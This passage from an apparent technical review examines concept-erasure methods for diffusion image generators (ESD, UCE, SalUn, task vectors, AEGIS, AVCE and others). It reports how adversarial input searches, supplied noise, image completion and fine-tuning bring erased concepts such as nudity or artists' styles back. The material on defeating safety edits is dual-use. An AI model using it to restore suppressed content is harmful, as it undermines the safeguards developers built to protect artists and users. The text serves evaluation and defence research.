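Task vectors reach a similar end with ordinary training. Pham and colleagues first fine-tune the denoiser to draw the concept even better than it already does. They take the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the original ones, called the task vector, and subtract a multiple of it from the original model:

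$$\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}},\qquad \theta_{\text{edited}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}-\alpha\tau$$

If fine-tuning on donkeys raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the task vector has 0.03 in that position, and subtracting it with $\alpha = 2$ gives an edited weight of 0.50 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.44. The fine-tuning pictures all have a blank caption, so the subtraction isn't tied to any particular word. In the group's digit model, after ordinary fine-tuning against the unwanted digit, some prompts still produced it almost every time. Subtracting a task vector lowered the digit's probability across all the prompts the group searched.

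The method assumes that if moving the weights one way improves an ability, moving them the other way damages that ability and little else. Neural networks are not linear, and Pham and colleagues say it is unclear when the assumption holds. To limit the damage that strong edits do to other abilities, they leave some blocks of the denoiser unedited. They choose $\alpha$ by testing the model on varied inputs as well as on the concept's name.

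Fan and colleagues also restrict which weights may move. SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, calculates how strongly the error on the forget set depends on each weight and builds a mask from the result:

$$m=\mathbb{1}\big(\,|\nabla_\theta L(\theta;D_f)|\ge\gamma\,\big)$$

The mask is 1 for weights that may change and 0 for the rest. With the threshold $\gamma$ at the median, half of them may change. For four weights with gradients of 0.9, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.02, the median size is 0.3, so SalUn trains the first and the third. It then minimises

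$$\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c')-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)\rVert^2+\beta\,L(\theta;D_r)$$

where $c$ is the erased concept, $c'$ is a different one, and $D_r$ is a set of pictures to retain. The mask matters a good deal. When Fan and colleagues replaced it with a random one, the model produced noise for the erased class and poorer pictures of others.

SalUn selects the weights to change as gradient ascent would, but its loss again makes one name behave like another. In Fan and colleagues' own test on ten objects, a classifier failed to find the erased object in 99.82 percent of pictures, and the quality of other pictures held up. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) later compared SalUn with ESD at erasing nudity. SalUn resisted attempts to restore the concept much better, but its picture quality fell. Its FID, which measures the distance between generated and real pictures, rose from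 16.7 to 33.6, compared with 18.2 for ESD.

### Steering without changing the weights

Some methods act only while the model is making a picture. In negative prompting, a common user technique, the unwanted concept takes the place of the blank prompt in classifier-free guidance, so that guidance pushes the picture away from it. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, keep the blank and add a third prediction for the unwanted concept, $c_S$:

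$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t)+s\,\big(\epsilon(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon(z_t)-\gamma\big),\qquad \gamma=\mu\,\big(\epsilon(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon(z_t)\big)$$

Here $c_p$ is the user's prompt. The factor $\mu$ is set separately for each number in the grid and never exceeds 1. It is zero wherever the prediction for the prompt exceeds the prediction for the unwanted concept by at least a small threshold, so the correction applies only where the method treats the prompt as leading towards the concept.

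Suppose the unwanted concept is a garbage truck and the prompt is "a busy street". For one number in the model's prediction, the value is 0.2 with a blank prompt, 0.5 with the street prompt and 0.6 with the truck prompt. Ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 produces 2.45. The street value is below the truck value, so the correction applies. With $\mu$ at 1, $\gamma$ is 0.4 and the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.55. If the truck value were 0.4 instead, the street value would exceed it by 0.1. That is more than the threshold, which Schramowski and colleagues set between 0 and 0.03, so the correction would not apply and the result would stay at 2.45.

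The correction starts only after the first few denoising steps, which determine the overall composition, so the rest of the street should look much the same. Each step needs three predictions instead of two, so it takes about 50% more computation.

*SAFREE* (2024) presents a method that works mainly on the prompt. It finds the directions in text space that unwanted concepts occupy and moves the prompt's vectors away from those directions. Because the method needs no training, its developers could also apply it to two models newer than Stable Diffusion 1.4. It reduced unsafe pictures by 48 percent on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger U-Net, and by 47 percent on Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer.

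These methods can only make the model avoid a concept, because everything it learned remains in the weights. Like filters, they are much harder to bypass on a hosted model than on a downloaded copy.

### Erasing again whatever still works

The word "burro" in the earlier example suggests a remedy: after erasing a concept, search for other inputs that still produce it, erase those too, and repeat. In general terms, the developer tries to solve

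$$\min_\theta\Big[\max_{c'\in S}L_{\text{erase}}(\theta;c')+\lambda L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)\Big]$$

where $S$ is the set of inputs that the search covers. The inner step looks for the input on which the erasure currently works worst, and the outer step changes the weights to deal with it. The second term, $L_{\text{keep}}$, penalises damage to everything else. Machine-learning researchers call this adversarial training, and they had long used it to make image classifiers harder to fool.

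RECE applies the loop to the kind of closed-form editing UCE uses. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) describes it as a fast method that repeatedly removes text vectors from which the concept can re-emerge, while affecting unrelated concepts as little as possible. STEREO works in two separate stages. It first searches for a set of inputs that still produce the concept, then fine-tunes the model against them while trying to preserve its other abilities.

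AdvUnlearn runs the loop on ESD's objective and adds a penalty for changing the model's response to a list of retained concepts. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that its developers tried it on different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that editing the text encoder gave the strongest resistance. But editing the text encoder leaves every weight of the denoiser unchanged, so the network that generates the image keeps whatever it learned about the concept.

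Li and colleagues argue that these loops still use the wrong target. They erased one word with ESD and measured how much the model's noise predictions changed for related words. The predictions changed a lot for the closest synonym but hardly at all for more distant ones. Their method, AEGIS, therefore replaces the fixed erasure target with one that the program recalculates throughout training. The new target approximates the centre of the group of related words, so each edit should affect all of them.

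AEGIS also protects other concepts without a set of retained pictures. It penalises the distance between the new weights and the original ones, $\tfrac12\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, but only when an erasing step would increase that distance. If $g_e$ is the gradient of the erasing loss and $g_r$ that of the penalty, the program replaces $g_e$ in such cases with

$$\hat g=g_e-\omega\,\frac{\langle g_e,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

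For example, suppose that $g_e$ is (1, −1) and $g_r$ is (0, 1). The second weight has already risen by 1, and the next step would raise it further. With $\omega = 1$, the corrected gradient is (1, 0), so the step changes only the first weight. The program keeps $\omega$ small early in training to prioritize erasure.

Li and colleagues prove that the correction doesn't stop the erasing loss from reaching a minimum, apart from one degenerate case. The proof assumes a convex loss, meaning one that is bowl-shaped with no separate dips, but a deep network's loss generally isn't convex. Their experiments are better support for AEGIS, which withstood the searches they tried better than earlier methods did, though some attempts still succeeded.

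Repeating the loop cannot guarantee that a concept is removed, because each round deals only with inputs that its search can find. Each round also changes the weights further, and the side effects can accumulate. Still, these methods do more than redirect a single name, so a developer who wants removal has more reason to start from them, or from task vectors, than from ESD or UCE.

| Family | What the developer alters | Cost | What stays untouched |
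|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Cross-attention layers (ESD-x) or the other denoiser layers (ESD-u) | 200 to 1,000 training steps, no pictures needed | The text encoder and the layers outside the chosen group |
| UCE | Key and value matrices in cross-attention | Under a minute, no training | All other layers of the denoiser, and the text encoder |
| Gradient ascent | Denoiser weights | Fine-tuning on pictures of the concept | The text encoder |
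| Task vectors | Denoiser weights, except in exempted blocks | One fine-tuning run, a subtraction and tests to choose the strength | The exempted blocks and the text encoder |
| SalUn | About half of the weights it considers | A gradient calculation, then fine-tuning on pictures to forget and to retain | The other half |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, SAFREE | How the model runs | No training; Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction per step | All weights |
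| RECE, AdvUnlearn, STEREO, AEGIS | Cross-attention matrices, the denoiser or the text encoder, depending on the method | Repeated searching and editing | Inputs that no search found; the whole denoiser if the edit is to the text encoder |

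## Avoiding a concept and losing it

Suppose a developer erases "donkey" from two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, one with UCE and the other with gradient ascent. Both copies now produce a clean picture of something else for that word. This is weak evidence that either copy can no longer draw donkeys, because an unedited model also produces a clean picture from a random string of letters. Lu and colleagues start from this problem and describe how avoidance and removal might each work.

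In guidance-based avoidance, an edit meant to erase donkeys interferes with how a prompt guides the picture. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes donkey pictures less likely in general, ideally so unlikely that no input produces one.

The two mechanisms should produce different behaviour. After avoidance, the model should draw donkeys again when given some other input or a visual hint, and neighbour concepts (close ones that should survive, such as horses) should be little affected. What it draws in place of a donkey should vary from picture to picture, since the word no longer steers it towards anything in particular. After removal, no test should bring the donkey back, and neighbours should be more affected. The word still steers the model towards donkeys, so it should consistently draw the nearest thing it still can, perhaps a horse.

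### The first searches

Pham and colleagues provided the first broad evidence in 2023. For each of the seven erasure methods they tested, a program searched for a new word vector that would make the edited model draw the erased concept. The program had some example pictures and could read the model's weights but not change them.

With ESD, a classifier recognised the erased object in 0.2 percent of pictures when the prompt named it and in 60.1 percent after the search. The rate for the unedited model was 77.9 percent. Across all seven methods, the average rose from 9.9 to 57.9 percent. Safe Latent Diffusion (79.5 percent) and Negative Prompt (76.2 percent) had the highest rates after the search, as one would expect, since neither changes the model's weights. For artistic styles, 50 people rated from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched an artist's work. The average rating was 1.31 after erasure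 and 3.7 after the search.

Pham and colleagues also took a vector they had found on an edited model and gave it to the unedited model, which drew the erased style too. This makes it less likely that the search had merely exploited a quirk introduced by the edit.

Pham and colleagues concluded that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented", which goes further than their own figures. After Forget-Me-Not erased churches, the classifier recognised none in 500 pictures, even with the vector found by the search. The result was the same for English springers. Parachutes, erased with the same method, came back in 93.4 percent of pictures. The researchers note that models that resisted the search could also be poor at drawing unrelated things.

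### Four kinds of probe

One kind of search cannot separate avoidance from removal, because a model might resist that search and fail another test. Lu and colleagues therefore used a range of tests, which they call probes. They applied seven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and erased ten objects, including a garbage truck, a golf ball and a church, and three styles: Van Gogh's, Picasso's and Andy Warhol's. Their probes were of four kinds:

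- Input search: a program looks for inputs that make the edited model draw the concept, either among word vectors or among actual words and word fragments.
- Visual context: the edited model completes a picture of the concept that has a patch missing, or finishes one that the original model began.
- Added noise: the tester adds extra randomness while the model is drawing and keeps the best of many results.
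- Tracing: the tester follows how the pictures for the concept's name change as the edit gets stronger.

The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognised concepts the edit should have left unchanged.

| Method | Asked by name | Vector search | Word search | Finishing the original's picture | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
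|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

UCE and ESD-x behave as expected of methods that make a model avoid a concept without losing it. Both seem to work when the prompt names the concept, but the vector search brings it back in 71.2 percent of pictures for UCE and 65.9 percent for ESD-x, not far below the original model's rate of about 78 percent. Both also leave unrelated concepts nearly intact. Gradient ascent is at the other extreme, where the vector search almost never recovers the concept but the model is much worse at drawing other things.

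Despite that general damage, gradient ascent seems to have destroyed something specific to the erased concept. The low scores alone don't show this, since a model that produced only noise would pass every probe. But the gradient-ascent models still drew unrelated concepts recognisably in 52.2 percent of pictures, about two thirds of the normal rate, and general damage of that size cannot explain a fall to 0.6 percent for the erased concept.

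STEREO is harder to classify. It did best when the prompt named the concept, and it withstood both input searches well, as its developers designed it to. But its resistance to unusual inputs doesn't carry over fully to visual hints. When STEREO's models took over pictures that the original model had begun, the concept appeared in 3.2 percent of finished pictures after an early handover and 21.2 percent after a somewhat later one, when the picture was still mostly noise. After the same later handover, the rates for gradient ascent and task vectors were only 3.2 and 6.1 percent.

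The two input searches can also give different results. Against RECE, the word search succeeded only 7.2 percent of the time and the vector search 58.2 percent. A developer who ran only the word search would rank RECE about level with gradient ascent. The lower figure may be more relevant for a hosted model whose users can only type words, but it is a poor measure of how much of the concept the model retains.

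The added-noise results aren't comparable with rates for single pictures because the tester picks the best of 24 pictures for each prompt. The probe is still a useful check on the others, since in some cases it recovered churches from gradient-ascent and STEREO models after both input searches had failed. Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives an erased concept some chance of reappearing, but the proof assumes the disputed point that the edited model retains a weak signal of the concept.

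In the tracing experiment, gradient ascent and task vectors tended to produce one consistent replacement for the erased concept. ESD produced varied pictures, similar to those the model generates without a prompt. Both results fit the predictions, but a consistent replacement does not prove that the concept was removed. Adaptive Guided Erasure, for example, trains a model towards one replacement without requiring it to lose the original concept. Lu and colleagues accept that avoidance can also produce consistent replacements, and they use tracing only to supplement the other probes.

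### Whether the tester supplied the concept

The main objection is that a probe may put the concept into the picture instead of revealing that the model still has it. The vector search is clearly open to this objection, because its inventors designed it to teach a model new things from a user's example pictures. If it can teach an unedited model an unfamiliar object, it might also teach an edited model what a garbage truck looks like.

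Pham and colleagues ran two controls to address this. In the first, they searched for vectors for four film characters. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in LAION-5B, but the team found few pictures of Gwen Stacy and none of Spider-Man 2099, whose film came out after the dataset. The search worked much worse for those two. In the second control, they trained two small models on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one without zeros, and searched both for a zero. The search worked worse on the model trained without zeros.

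The digit experiment is the cleaner of the two because its second model meets the retraining standard exactly. The film-character experiment is less clear-cut, since a model that can draw Spider-Man already has much of what it needs to draw Spider-Man 2099. The bigger weakness is that Pham and colleagues report both controls only through example pictures, so "worse" could mean that the search nearly always failed or that it succeeded half as often. If someone trained Stable Diffusion without garbage trucks and the search still produced them 30 percent of the time, about half of the 57 percent that Pham and colleagues measured for trucks after ESD would need another explanation.

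The relative sizes of the word vector and the denoiser support their side. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a word vector has 768 numbers, while the denoiser has about 860 million weights. Since 768 numbers seem too few to specify what trucks look like from many angles and in many settings, most of the detail probably comes from the denoiser. The vector might still describe a truck by combining other concepts the model has learned. Either way, a user can get a picture of a truck, so the erasure fails under the effort standard.

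Probes that supply part of an image are more open to the objection, because an unfinished picture can already contain a rough layout of the concept. Pham and colleagues' controls don't cover these probes, but Lu and colleagues' results offer a partial control. Starting from the same kind of unfinished picture, UCE's models produced the concept 62.1 percent of the time and gradient ascent's only 3.2 percent, so the unfinished picture is not enough by itself. But gradient ascent actively trains a model to do badly on the concept, and a model that had never seen a church might do better than 3.2 percent. Without a baseline from such a model, it is unclear how much of STEREO's 21.2 percent reflects residual ability.

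The missing-patch probe is weaker still. The classifier judged the whole picture, and the patch covered only about a fifth of it, so much of the object could remain visible. Even the gradient-ascent models scored 61.7 percent, compared with 77.7 percent for the original. A more informative score measures how well the patch alone matches the concept's name. It was 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for task vectors and 22.7 for STEREO. Although task vectors did well against the vector search, Lu and colleagues also show a task-vector model filling in a recognisable piece of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. However, a model that had never learned the style might be able to copy it from the surrounding brushstrokes, which give strong clues.

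The problem is most acute when the tester supplies an entire picture. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, took existing pictures of erased concepts and looked for starting noise from which an edited model would reproduce them. They did this for nine methods and six concepts, including churches, parachutes and Van Gogh's style, and the copies were generally close to the originals. They then asked whether the starting noise was unusual, using the ratio

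$$d=\frac{\text{EMD}(E,\mathcal{N})}{\text{EMD}(R,\mathcal{N})}$$

Here $E$ is the set of likelihood scores for the noise behind pictures of the erased concept, $R$ is the set for ordinary photographs, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the set for fresh random noise. The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far one set of values must shift to match another. A ratio near 1 means the erased concept is about as easy to reach as anything else. The highest ratio in their main test was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, while their illustration of successful forgetting has a ratio of 43. They also found that many different noise patterns led to the same picture.

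This shows that the edited models can still reproduce such pictures, but not that they retain the concept. The starting noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture, so it can specify nearly everything in the picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues' own check illustrates this. They cut a photograph of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and had a model from which churches had supposedly been erased reproduce the shuffled image. When they put the squares of the reproduction back in order, its similarity to the word "church" was only 10 percent lower than the original photograph's, though a classifier no longer recognised a church.

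They reply that the jumble needed noise that was less likely and came out as a poorer copy, so their measure does detect strange pictures. That is true, but it only shows that the measure separates photographs from jumbles. Their experiments don't include the relevant comparison, which is between churches and some ordinary object that the model has never seen.

The first premise of the fragility argument, that edits mostly produce avoidance, therefore holds up well for UCE, ESD-x and RECE. The vector search, which has the best controls of the probes, brought concepts back in more than half of the pictures from these three methods. ESD-u is an intermediate case. The premise looks doubtful for gradient ascent and task vectors, which damage the concept itself and, as a later section explains, tend to damage other concepts too. This evidence comes from one 2022 model and a small set of objects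 and styles.

### Training against the audit

*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AVCE, a method meant to change parts of the denoiser that earlier edits left alone. The paper notes that the key and value matrices in cross-attention hold only 2.23 percent of the denoiser's weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27 percent in Stable Diffusion XL. AVCE edits the self-attention layers as well as the cross-attention layers, then fine-tunes both with checks built into the training.

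In one of these checks, the program temporarily restores the original cross-attention weights, as if someone had undone that half of the edit. It then lowers

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\text{restored}}(c)-\epsilon_{\text{restored}}(\varnothing)\rVert^2$$

where $c$ is the concept's name and $\varnothing$ is a blank prompt. If the model predicts 0.5 for some number with "garbage truck" and 0.2 with a blank, this term is 0.09. Training pushes it towards zero by changing only the self-attention weights, so those layers learn to disregard the word even when its link to the picture is intact.

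Deng and colleagues test the edited model by giving it a noisy picture of the erased concept and a blank prompt, then measuring a classifier's confidence that the finished picture still shows the concept. After AVCE had erased ten objects at once from Stable Diffusion XL, the average confidence was 0.18. For six other methods it was between 0.62 and 0.85, and two more, UCE and RECE, ruined the model. On Flux, a diffusion transformer, AVCE scored 0.29 and the others 0.63 to 0.76.

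These comparisons are less informative than they look, because the other methods had barely erased anything. When a prompt named one of the ten objects, the unedited Stable Diffusion XL drew it recognisably 87.2 percent of the time. ESD's model still did so 77.8 percent of the time and STEREO's 72.2 percent, compared with 8.2 percent for AVCE. Failing the audit doesn't reveal a hidden ability if the model still draws the object on request. Deng and colleagues' example of golf balls in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is more informative, because methods that blocked text searches still failed the audit. But the audit starts from a less noisy picture than Lu and colleagues' test does, so there is more reason to worry that the tester is supplying the concept.

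Deng and colleagues also say they use the audit's signal inside the erasure procedure, and the audit is then their main test of whether AVCE works. The training terms are calculated differently from the audit but target the same weakness. STEREO shows the risk of relying on this kind of evidence. Its developers trained it against input searches, and it does well on them, but it does worse when it has to finish a picture. AVCE might have a similar gap that its own audit doesn't test for.

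Other evidence for AVCE comes from three kinds of prompt search, which succeeded against it 14.5 to 17.2 percent of the time on the ten objects, compared with 68.2 to 80.4 percent against STEREO. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a single audit, tried no search designed to defeat AVCE, and did not check whether fine-tuning would bring the concepts back.

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different text-free probe, which looks for starting noise that recreates the concept. In a test on Van Gogh's style, five kinds of text search never succeeded against STEREO and a sixth succeeded 4 percent of the time. The text-free probe succeeded 46 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent on the unedited model. The paper's own method, also called VisualErase, pairs each Van Gogh-style picture with a realistic version of the same scene and trains the model to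 steer from the Van Gogh style towards the realistic version, both with the prompt and with a blank prompt.

They then removed parts of the training to see which ones mattered. With only the prompted half of the training, the text-free probe still succeeded 66 percent of the time. With only the blank half, it succeeded 2 percent of the time, and with both halves it never succeeded. This is direct evidence that an objective like ESD's, which targets only the response to a name, leaves much of the ability in place.

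It is unclear whether VisualErase removes the style. Its training teaches the model to turn one kind of picture into another, which could be a visual form of avoidance. Its perfect score comes from only 50 test cases, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 6 percent. The paper's lead author also led the work on the text-free probe, which is the method's hardest test.

A fairer evaluation would keep some probes out of a method's development, as machine-learning researchers do with test data. It would also run each probe on a model trained without the concept to establish a baseline score, which may not be zero. An edited model that scored well below this baseline would probably be steering away from something it could still represent.

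### What an edit gives away

An edit can also reveal which concept a developer erased. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a largely overlapping team, showed this by comparing the weights of edited models with those of the originals. Its method, TRACER, requires both sets of weights and a list of candidate words. It works without information about how the developer erased the concepts or how many there were, and it generates no pictures.

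The donkey example for UCE shows why this is possible. The edit changed the layer's matrix from (1, 0.5) to (0, 0.5), a difference of (−1, 0). "Donkey" is (1, 0) and "farm" is (0, 1), so the difference lies entirely along the "donkey" direction. Real edits change many large matrices and disturb related words too, but they leave a similar trace.

Deng and colleagues tested TRACER on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 edited with twelve erasure methods, including ESD, UCE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO, with up to 20 erased concepts for the methods that could handle that many. In every setting, TRACER identified all the erased concepts and no others for at least 94 percent of the edited models. It was about as accurate on Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. Comparing the images the two models generate is far less effective. When ESD had erased five concepts and the testers knew the number, image comparison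 identified 16.2 percent of them and TRACER identified all of them.

The information about the erased concept comes from the difference between the original and edited models, so it doesn't show that the edited model can still draw the concept. Even an edit that removed the concept completely could leave a trace. Anyone who has the original model can already draw the concept, but the comparison can reveal the developer's choice of what to erase, which may be confidential. If a developer removes a painter's style from a public model at the painter's request and then publishes the edited weights, other people may be able to work out who asked.

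## Why erased concepts return after further training

The probes in the previous section did not change the edited weights, but anyone who downloads a model can also train it further. Some people may deliberately retrain it on the erased concept. Many more fine-tune models for harmless reasons, and this can also bring back an erased concept, an effect called resurgence. The concept then sometimes appears even when the prompt asks for something else.

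### Retraining on the erased concept

Deliberate retraining can quickly bring back concepts that ESD and UCE have erased. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten everyday objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then retrained the edited models in two ways, with full access to the weights. A classifier recognised the objects in 74.9 percent of the unedited model's pictures. After ESD the rate was 0.5 percent, and the two kinds of retraining raised it to 76.7 and 47.0 percent. After UCE it was 11.2 percent, and retraining raised it to 48.8 and 58.3 percent. Each retraining run they timed took less than seven minutes on one GPU.

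Both erasures fail the effort standard on a downloadable model. The results are weaker evidence that the ability to draw the object survived erasure, because one kind of retraining uses pictures of the object and may teach it afresh. After this retraining, the UCE model drew a recognisable chain saw 98.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent for the unedited model, so the pictures probably taught it something. Liu and Zhang didn't include a model trained without chain saws, which would have been a useful comparison. They also measured retraining time only for cassette players, which the unedited model rarely draws recognisably.

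### Return after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on other subjects largely avoids this problem, because a model can't learn what a donkey looks like from pictures without donkeys. If the model then generates donkeys again, most of the detail must already have been in its weights.

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, ran this test on seven erasure methods. Three of them were ESD, UCE and SalUn. The others were:

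- SDD, which trains the model to respond to the erased name as it does to a blank prompt
- MACE, which combines a closed-form edit with LoRA training
- SHS, which finds the most influential weights and retrains them, much as SalUn does
- EraseDiff, which treats erasing and retaining as two linked optimisation problems

The researchers erased 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds) or a group of unsafe subjects. Then they fine-tuned each edited model on harmless pictures from the same broad category, using 250 pictures of ten other celebrities for the celebrities and pictures of things like trout, roses and lobsters for the objects. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew a recognisable version of the erased concept when asked, on a scale from 0 to 1.

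| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 | 0.950 | 0.192 | 0.990 |
| SDD | 0.556 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
| SalUn | 0.363 | 0.939 | 0.831 | 0.913 |
| SHS | 0.075 | 0.893 | 0.399 | 0.999 |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 | 0.693 | 0.002 | 0.995 |
| MACE | 0.042 | 0.391 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| UCE | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.030 |

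EraseDiff's result on objects is the most striking. The edited model passed the naming standard almost perfectly, but fine-tuning on trout and roses then undid nearly all of the erasure. The celebrities ESD had erased also came back almost completely. Some other rows are less informative. For example, SalUn had never really erased the objects, so its rise from 0.831 to 0.913 is weak evidence of resurgence. The celebrity test is also less "unrelated" than it sounds, because portraits of different celebrities have a lot in common.

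Resurgence was weaker for Iron Man. The largest increase was EraseDiff's, from 0 to 0.367, but this test used only five prompts. On unsafe subjects, ESD's score rose from 0.547 to 0.840 and EraseDiff's from 0.317 to 0.876, but neither method had erased these subjects well to begin with. Suriyakumar and colleagues also report results for three of the methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1. ESD's celebrity score rose from 0.291 to 0.929, but Iron Man did not return. For ESD, but not the other six methods, resurgence became more severe as the number of erased concepts grew.

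Other groups have found the same effect. *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025) reports that erased concepts return even when the fine-tuning prompts are general or unrelated. In a simpler setting, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made image classifiers forget particular training examples, which lowered accuracy on those examples to around 50 percent. Further training on only the remaining examples brought it back to nearly 100 percent. Erasing another concept is also further training, and *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2025) lists the reversal of earlier erasures as a known failure of repeated erasure.

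There is less evidence on newer generators. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, fine-tuned Flux.1 on Pokémon pictures without artists' signatures. When prompts asked for a signature, the share of pictures with one rose from 3 to 25 percent. This looks like resurgence, but Flux.1's developer has not published how it aligned the model, so it is unclear whether anyone had suppressed signatures on purpose.

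### The wrong concept in the picture

Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, erased objects sometimes appeared in pictures of other things. For example, a model that had cars erased drew one when asked for an aeroplane. They counted only prompts that had not produced an erased object before fine-tuning. Across about 2,000 prompts, the rate was below 1 percent for every erasure method. It was highest for SDD, at 0.77 percent, and zero for SalUn, SHS and EraseDiff.

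After UCE had erased three objects, 0.37 percent of pictures contained one of them, even though the model resisted prompts that named them. At this rate, a service that made a million pictures would produce 3,700 containing an erased object. Some of these may be coincidences, since an unedited model might also sometimes put a car beside an aeroplane.

### Why UCE holds up

UCE almost completely prevented erased celebrities and objects from returning. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that this is because UCE maps the erased name directly to a broader concept and changes only the cross-attention layers. They ruled out the possibility that fine-tuning had simply missed those layers. After UCE had erased 100 celebrities, the score stayed at 0.001 when they fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers and rose to just 0.003 when they fine-tuned the whole model.

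The algebra of these layers offers a likely reason. If $W$ is a key or value matrix, $c$ is a word's vector and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $Wc$, the gradient for the matrix is

$$\nabla_W L=\delta\,c^{T}$$

so each caption changes $W$ only along the vectors of its own words. In the earlier donkey example, "donkey" was (1, 0), "farm" was (0, 1), and UCE changed the matrix to (0, 0.5). Fine-tuning on captions that contain only "farm" can change the second number but never the first, so "donkey" still gives 0. A related word is riskier. "Burro" was (0.6, 0.8), and its output after the edit was 0.4. If fine-tuning restores that output to 1 by the shortest route, the matrix becomes (0.36, 0.98), and "donkey" gives 0.36 again. ESD-u, by contrast, changes layers that help to draw every picture, so almost any fine-tuning can disturb its edit.

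Later tests with different fine-tuning pictures fit this account. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) fine-tuned edited models on increasingly distant subjects and tested them at ten checkpoints. They counted a concept as having returned if a classifier recognised it in at least 30 percent of pictures and a text-matching score was close to the original model's. Van Gogh's style returned at checkpoint 6 after ESD-u but never after ESD-x or UCE, which edit only cross-attention. Golf balls returned at checkpoint 1 after ESD-u and at checkpoint 4 after ESD-x. UCE had failed to erase golf balls in the first place.

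UCE best survives harmless fine-tuning, but it is also one of the methods that leave most of the ability to generate erased concepts in place. The vector search brought erased concepts back in most of the UCE models' pictures, and Liu and Zhang's retraining did so in about half or more. UCE also does poorly on broad subjects. Its score on the unsafe subjects was already 0.649 before any fine-tuning.

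### A linear model of resurgence

To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a much simpler denoiser with no prompt and a single matrix $W$, which multiplies the noisy picture $x_t$ to predict the noise. The erased concept is a set of directions in picture space, called the forgotten subspace. Perfect erasure means that $W$ produces no output in those directions. The gradients from fine-tuning span another subspace, which is unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the forgotten subspace when picture space has many dimensions. If it is not, part of each update lies in the forgotten subspace and so affects the erased concept.

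A small overlap can have a large effect if the loss has low curvature, meaning that its slope changes slowly as a weight moves. Suppose one weight, $u$, controls horses and another, $v$, controls donkeys. The original model had $v = 1$, and erasure set it to 0. Someone now fine-tunes the model on horses, starting from $u = v = 0$, and the loss is

$$L(u,v)=\tfrac12(u-1)^2-0.05\,v+\tfrac12 k v^2$$

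The initial gradient is (−1, −0.05), so the pull towards donkeys is a twentieth of the pull towards horses. The donkey weight stops moving when the slope reaches zero, at $v = 0.05/k$, where $k$ is the curvature. If $k = 1$, it stops at 0.05 and the erasure mostly holds, but if $k = 0.05$, it returns to 1 because the horse pictures do little to limit the drift.

In the linear denoiser, the corresponding bound on the update $\Delta W$ is

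$$\lVert P_C\,\Delta W\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\bar\alpha_t\lambda+(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

Here $P_C$ picks out the part of the update in the forgotten subspace, $\gamma$ measures the overlap from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures in any forgotten direction. (The paper's main statement has twice this value, but its proof supports only this one.) At a low-noise step ($\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$) with overlap $\gamma = 0.04$, the bound is 0.063 if $\lambda = 1$ and 0.63 if $\lambda = 0$. Pictures that hardly vary in any forgotten direction therefore allow an update about ten times as large.

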